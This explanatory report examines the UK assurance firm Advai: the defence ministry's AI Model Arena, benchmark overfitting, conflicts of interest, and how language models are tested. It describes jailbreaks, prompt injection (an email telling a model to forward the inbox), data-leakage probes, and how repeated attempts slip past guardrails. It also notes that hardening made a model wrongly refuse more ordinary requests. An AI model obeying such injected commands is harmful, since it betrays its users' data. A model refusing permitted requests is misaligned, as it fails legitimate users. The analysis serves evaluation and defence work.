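Fawcett also denies that the Arena is benchmarking, arguing that traditional benchmarks score models on narrow, fixed datasets, while the Arena uses scenarios with varied inputs, changing conditions and attempts at deception. But a benchmark is ordinarily any standard test that lets people compare results, and the Arena fits that description because it gives every model the same tests and ranks the scores. The ministry wrote that the tool can automate evaluation "against Defence benchmarks", and DASA lists benchmarking among Advai's services.

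More realistic tests would make the Arena a better benchmark, but developers could still train a model to do well on a known test without making it dependable in use. Fawcett attributes this weakness to traditional benchmarks.

Some of the distortion requires no cheating. Suppose 100 suppliers submit models that would each be right 80% of the time in service, and the Arena tests each on 1,000 photographs. Chance gives each score a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points. If the models' errors are independent, the highest of the 100 scores will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, so the winner will score about 83% despite being no better than the model in last place. The real effect would be smaller, because models tested on the same photographs tend to make some of the same mistakes. A supplier could gain a similar false advantage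 by submitting many versions of one model and keeping the one that scores highest.

Feedback to suppliers adds to the problem, though it is also one of the Arena's main benefits. A supplier that learns its model misses vehicles in snow might train it on more snowy photographs, as the ministry wants, or might just adjust it until it passes those particular test images. The score on the old images rises either way, so the ministry can tell whether the model has really improved only by testing it on new ones.

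Organisers of machine learning contests often deal with this by reserving a second hidden dataset for the final ranking and limiting the number of submissions. The swarm competition's Stage 2 might partly serve the same purpose, since a model tuned too closely to the Stage 1 data should do worse on more representative data. According to DSEI Gateway's *UK to launch AI Model Arena to support suppliers* (2025), a report on a defence exhibition's news site, the Arena would use either open-source data or data from the ministry. Suppliers may already have trained their models on open-source images, so the ministry's unpublished images would make a more reliable test.

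### Advai's independence

Advai has no model of its own to favour, which makes it a more credible judge than a company that sells AI systems. It has closer ties to the ministry through DASA and Dstl, which are both part of the ministry and have funded Advai's research since 2020. Advai also now does other work for the centre that runs the Arena.

That work comes from a £17.5 million award for technical support to the DAIC in December 2025. The award drew 49 tenders and went to five companies, each with its own lot, according to the Ministry of Defence's *AI Technical & Data Science Support* (2025):

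| Lot | Subject | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI data and technology | Capgemini |
| 2 | AI assurance | Deloitte |
| 3 | Generative AI | Applied Data Science Partners |
| 4 | Battlespace advantage | Rowden Technologies |
| 5 | Data science | Advai |

The notice gives no value for any single lot, so Advai's share of the £17.5 million is unknown. Advai specialises in assurance, so it is perhaps surprising that it won the data science lot while Deloitte won the assurance lot. All five companies help the ministry rather than the suppliers who sell to it, which fits Advai's role in the Arena. A conflict of interest would arise if Advai's data scientists helped to build a system that the Arena then compared with a supplier's product.

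NSSIF's role is harder to judge. The ministry and Fawcett both name the fund as a partner, but neither says whether it paid for the platform, invested in Advai, or holds shares in companies whose models the Arena might rank. Shares in those companies would be the most serious concern, and the ministry could show whether the fund holds any by publishing a list of its investments.

Advai's commercial work could also create a conflict of interest. It sells testing to AI developers, and DASA credits it with a system that can automatically retrain models in the field. A supplier might hire Advai to prepare a model for the Arena, or to repair one that had scored badly there. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that this has happened, but the ministry's announcement does not mention a rule against it or a way for suppliers to appeal against a score.

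The safeguards it describes deal mainly with marking. A ministry spokesperson told DSEI Gateway that every supplier gets the same problem and that the platform assesses them "automatically, against the same criteria". Automatic marking makes it hard to favour a supplier once the test has begun, but people choose the images, attacks and weights beforehand, and those choices could still be biased. An outside reviewer who could inspect them in confidence would protect suppliers better than automation alone.

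### One tester or several

The best argument for a single neutral tester is that the ministry doesn't have enough experts to staff several. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarises statements from the officers responsible for AI in its 17 component organisations, which range from the Army to the UK Hydrographic Office. All of the officers reported a shortage of suitably qualified people, which the report describes as the most significant challenge. It also warns of duplicated work where organisations lack the experience to judge what suppliers offer. If the Army and the Navy each tested the same detector in their own way, the supplier would have to prepare twice and nobody could compare the scores.

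A single tester's mistakes would affect every purchase that relied on its scores. If Advai's attacks were too weak, every supplier's model would look safer than it was, and nobody could tell from the leaderboard. CSIS propose that the ministry should be able to buy testing from accredited outside companies, under contracts separate from those for the AI systems themselves. The ministry could do this and still keep a shared platform by having a second company attack the three or four leading models before it awards a contract, which would cost far less than testing every model twice.

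## Language models, dashboards and compliance evidence

A language model answers in open text, so a tester can't score it by comparing each answer with a correct label, as the Arena does with an object detector. The tester has to decide beforehand which answers count as failures, and that depends on what the model is for. For example, explaining how to pick a lock is a failure for a bank's chatbot but not for a locksmith's training tool.

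Advai starts by agreeing with the customer on what the system must and must not do. It lists the risks and the controls that would contain them, and establishes which employees are responsible for what. It then picks attacks from its own library, runs them, and puts the results on a dashboard that the customer keeps using after launch.

### Attacks written in words

Advai says its current platform covers several kinds of failure. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that the model breaks its own rules, for example by asking for forbidden instructions as part of a story. In prompt injection, an attacker hides commands in material the model will read, such as an instruction in an email to forward the whole inbox. Testing for data leakage involves trying to extract private information from the model or from documents it can consult. Advai also tests for toxicity, meaning abusive or offensive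 answers, and for bias. A simple bias test sends the same loan query twice, changing only the applicant's name.

A tester can write such attacks by hand or use a program to search for them. A word can't change by a tiny amount, as a pixel can in an attack on an image model, so the program swaps words or characters and keeps the swaps that bring the model closer to the forbidden answer.

In its entry in the OECD catalogue, Advai claims to have optimised its attacks "across multiple models with different architectures", which makes them relevant to many other models. The usual way to do this is to define an error Lᵢ(a), which measures how far model i is from producing the forbidden answer under attack a, and to look for the attack with the lowest average error across all the models. An attack that works about half the time on each of three models averages 50%, and is more likely to work on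 an unseen fourth model than an attack that works 90% of the time on one and 10% on the other two, which averages 37%.

Advai does not name the models it used, and the entry dates from June 2024, before most models a bank would consider today were released. The method is sound, but a customer needs to know how often current attacks work on current models.

### The claim to "immunise" a model

In the same entry, Advai also claims that it can "immunise" clients' models against similar attacks. It doesn't describe the procedure, but it mentions maintaining a "rewards prompt dataset", which suggests that it trains models on attack prompts and rewards safe answers. The client would need the right to retrain the model for this kind of training. A client that rents a model from a large developer may only be able to add guardrails around it.

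Retraining and guardrails both work best against attacks that resemble the ones the developer already has. To find out how far the protection extends, a tester would keep some attacks back, harden the model using the rest, and then try all of them. The results might look like these, which are invented:

| Prompts | Failures before hardening | Failures after hardening |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks used in the hardening | 40% | 2% |
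| Reworded versions of those attacks | 40% | 10% |
| A different kind of attack | 40% | 35% |
| Ordinary requests (failure = wrongly refused) | 1% | 6% |

A company could truthfully advertise that hardening cut successful attacks from 40% to 2%. The reworded attacks are a fairer test of Advai's claim, because Advai promises protection only against "similar" attacks, and the claim would largely hold up against them. But the model has hardly improved against a new kind of attack, and it now turns away six times as many legitimate customers.

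Advai publishes no such results, so its claim is plausible for close variants but unproven beyond them. "Immunise" is also too strong a word, because Advai itself warns in the service's catalogue entry that new threats "seem to emerge weekly" and that there is no guarantee the measures will be 100% effective. It says they "simply skew the risk calculation" in favour of deploying the model.

### Guardrails and live monitoring

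A guardrail can check the user's message before it reaches the model, or the model's answer before it reaches the user. Either way, it will miss some attacks and block some harmless messages, and the rarer attacks are, the larger the share of blocked messages that are harmless. If a chatbot receives 100,000 messages, of which 100 are attacks, a guardrail that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly blocks 1% of ordinary messages will stop 90 attacks and 999 harmless messages. About eleven in twelve blocked messages are then harmless, and ten attacks still get through. Advai tests guardrails for effectiveness, and a buyer should ask for both error rates.

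Attackers are more likely to get past the guardrail if they keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Monitoring can help, because 99 blocked attempts from one account are easy to spot.

Monitoring also matters because outside suppliers can update a model without the customer doing anything, which Advai gives as a reason for continued oversight. A customer can check for changes by running the same prompts before and after each update. If failures rise from 30 to 60 in 1,000 prompts, the model has almost certainly become worse, but a rise from 3 to 6 in 100 could easily be chance.

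In its entry on the government's website, Advai says the dashboard helps managers decide when to retrain, hold, withdraw or redeploy a model. It also admits that the dashboard covers only the models the organisation has connected, so a manager could see good scores and not know about a chatbot that the marketing department set up on its own.

### What a score of 70% means

The dashboard shows different measures to different readers. In sample screens on Advai's website, a view for legal staff scores "Data Privacy and Protection" at 50%, which Advai interprets as significant room for improvement. A view for security staff scores "Insecure Output Handling" at 70%, which Advai interprets as a moderate level of security.

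Advai does not explain on its site how it calculates either score, and gives no formula, number of prompts or list of attacks. Its description implies that a higher score is safer, but "insecure output handling" is the name of a fault, so a reader might take 70% to mean that the system is 70% insecure. The name may also confuse security staff, who normally use it for a program that uses a model's output without checking it, for example by running code the model wrote. Advai describes the risk as data "being intercepted or misused".

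A model's score can depend heavily on how the tester counts attempts. Language models often answer the same prompt differently each time, so a tester might send each prompt five times. If a model handles any single attempt safely 87% of the time, scoring each attempt separately gives 87%. Passing a prompt only when all five attempts are safe gives the same model about 50%, because 0.87 to the fifth power is 0.498.

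Even with a clear rule, the score needs its sample size. Take the simplest case, in which 70% is the share of prompts the model handled safely. A different selection of prompts would have given a slightly different figure, and a confidence interval shows how different. The Wilson interval is a standard choice for percentages. With a measured share p, n prompts and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are:

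(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

| Score | Prompts | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 37% to 63% |
| 70% | 50 | 56% to 81% |
| 70% | 1,000 | 67% to 73% |
| 100% | 50 | 93% to 100% |
| 100% | 1,000 | 99.6% to 100% |

A model that scores 70% on 50 prompts might handle only slightly more than half of prompts safely, or as many as four in five. A model with a perfect score on 50 prompts could still fail one time in 14, which would be alarming in a chatbot with access to bank accounts.

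None of these intervals covers attacks the tester did not try. They also depend on the prompts being independent, so 1,000 rewordings of the same 20 jailbreaks may provide little more evidence than the original 20.

Marking introduces errors, whether a person or another model does it. If 30 of 1,000 answers leak private data, a marker who spots 27 of them and wrongly flags 2% of the safe answers will report about 46 leaks, roughly 50% more than there were. A bigger sample doesn't fix this. Advai does not say on its site who or what marks the answers, so a customer should ask to see some marked transcripts along with the score.

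### Test results, mapped evidence and certificates

Advai offers evidence "mapped to" four documents: the EU AI Act, which is a law; the AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary guidance from the American standards agency NIST; ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI; and ISO/IEC 23894, which gives guidance on managing AI risks.

Mapping a result means filing it under the requirement it relates to. Article 15 of the EU AI Act, for instance, requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, so a jailbreak score of 70% belongs there. The mapping saves a compliance officer from searching for the right test, but the officer still has to judge whether 70% is appropriate under the law.

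An outside body can audit a company against ISO/IEC 42001 and issue a certificate. The certificate covers how the company manages AI, so a certified company could still run a chatbot that leaks data. ISO/IEC 23894 contains only guidance and isn't meant for certification.

| Item | What it establishes | Does Advai say it provides this? |
|---|---|---|
| Test result | How a model did on particular tests | Yes |
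| Mapped evidence | Which requirements the result bears on | Yes |
| Formal certification | That an organisation passed an outside audit against a standard | No |
| Entry in the government's portfolio of assurance techniques | That a company has described its method there | Advai has eight entries of its own |

Advai's wording sometimes blurs these differences. In its OECD entry, Advai claims that its language model framework "ensures compliance with regulatory requirements", which no set of tests can do. Its newer platform page uses the more accurate phrase "audit-ready artefacts", which describes material for an audit rather than a guarantee of passing one.

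The portfolio entries could mislead a buyer because they appear on the government's website, though the government does not endorse them. Carruthers describes the portfolio as carefully reviewed, but also advises organisations adopting AI that "you probably shouldn't mark your own homework". That advice also applies to the portfolio, since Advai supplied its own eight entries. Carruthers calls standardised assurance a "pipedream" for now, though insurers or governments may eventually make some tests compulsory.

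### Testing banks' AI with the Financial Conduct Authority

Through the FCA's AI Live Testing scheme, Advai had a chance to apply these methods to AI that banks were about to release. The FCA's £280,560 contract, for "AI assurance consultancy expertise", was due to run from 23 September 2025 to 19 June 2026. Advai (2025) describes its task as finding out how firms develop and test AI, identifying what works and what gets in the way, and helping to define good practice. Faculty, another AI company, says it helped with the scheme's original design.

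The FCA chose seven firms for the first group from 52 applications. It said many of their projects concerned ordinary customers, including help with debts, financial advice and complaints. The second group's projects include payments made by AI agents and checks for money laundering. The FCA described the eight firms in that group as new, although Scottish Widows had also been in the first.

In *AI Live Testing*, Towers (2026) explains for the FCA that each firm goes through a discovery phase, a check of its testing framework and then tests of the AI system. The "system" includes the model, its guardrails, the people who supervise it and the setting in which the firm uses it. The FCA chose this approach because the risks depend on how a model is used. A model that sorts complaints adequately might be dangerous if it recommended pensions. The scheme therefore doesn't rate the underlying models,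 and a bank couldn't use another bank's result to approve the same model for a different job.

The budget limited how thorough the work could be. At the £1,200 a day that the AI Safety Institute paid Advai in 2023, the FCA's contract would cover about 234 days, or about 16 days for each of the 15 places in the two groups. That is enough time to review a firm's tests and run some more, but probably not enough for a long search for rare failures.

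The contract allowed one extension, to 17 September 2026, but searches found no notice showing whether the FCA used it. In April 2026 the FCA still called Advai its technical partner for the second group, whose tests were due to continue until the end of the year. Even an extended contract would have ended more than three months before then, so either the FCA and Advai made a further agreement or Advai's part finished before the tests did.

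The FCA has since published guidance, *AI in financial services* (2026), which appeared on 19 October and gives examples of good and poor practice. The law firm Latham & Watkins, whose summary appears in LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), says the guidance focuses on the treatment of customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. The FCA has long said it won't write special rules for AI, and firms had struggled to see how the existing rules applied. Latham & Watkins expects closer supervision and advises firms to be ready to show evidence that they meet the FCA's expectations, which should help companies that sell such evidence.

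The guidance doesn't assess Advai's tests. The FCA drew its examples from AI Live Testing, its supervision of firms, its contacts with the industry and a separate scheme for earlier experiments. The FCA's evaluation of AI Live Testing, due in early 2027, should be more informative, especially if it reports how many faults the tests found that firms had missed.

### Work for the AI Safety Institute

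Advai's connection with the AI Safety Institute began with the institute's forerunner, the Frontier AI Taskforce. In *Announcing Advai's selection for the UK Government's Frontier AI Taskforce*, Carruthers (2023) said that Advai and the taskforce would explore the limitations and vulnerabilities of large language models and the resulting security problems.

Contracts Finder (2023) lists an award to Advai that fits this description. The £122,870 contract ran from 25 September to 20 November 2023 and paid for "Research into AI Safety regarding a unique capability Advai have". The buyer awarded it without a competition. The entry omits the buyer's name, and the contact's email address belongs to the energy department, so only the dates and the subject connect the contract to the taskforce. The institute's own 25-day contract followed in December.

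Advai therefore did short paid research on language models around the time the institute was being set up, worth about £153,000 if both contracts belong together. Searches found no published findings from either. Carruthers wrote that the partnership "gives validation" to Advai's technology, but the announcement came out while the research was still under way. The partnership shows that officials thought the technology worth investigating. It is unknown whether the institute, now called the AI Security Institute, kept using Advai's technology.

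### Who checks the testers

No one yet routinely checks the quality of British AI assurance firms. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the market and valued it at £1.01 billion in 2024. Independent testers like Advai made up a relatively small part of the market. According to the trade association techUK, the roadmap found that the quality of assurance companies' services was unclear and that arrangements for checking it were still being developed.

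In the meantime, buyers have to rely on partial checks. The FCA compared Advai with other bidders before hiring it. Advai's Cyber Essentials Plus certificate covers how Advai protects its own computers, so a testing company could hold one even if the attacks it uses in its tests are years out of date.

In response, the government launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium in June 2026. BCS, the professional body for computing, leads it. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), techUK runs the group that represents industry, including companies that build, buy and use AI. In its first year the consortium is supposed to produce a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and guidance on how much assurance firms should be told about the systems they test. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that the roadmap also proposes certification and accreditation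 for people who work in assurance.

The guidance on information could improve test results fairly soon. Burges Salmon note that companies may withhold information if nobody has told them what to share, which can leave a tester with only black-box access. The code and the skills framework will help buyers less in the short term, because they concern individuals' conduct and training, and a well-trained, honest tester can still run attacks that are too weak.

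Outside bodies check medical laboratories by sending them samples whose contents they already know. An organiser could check assurance firms the same way, by planting several weaknesses in a language model, giving it to the firms and counting how many each one finds. The consortium's first-year tasks don't include anything like this, but a large customer could try it on a small scale by planting a weakness in its own chatbot before Advai tests it.
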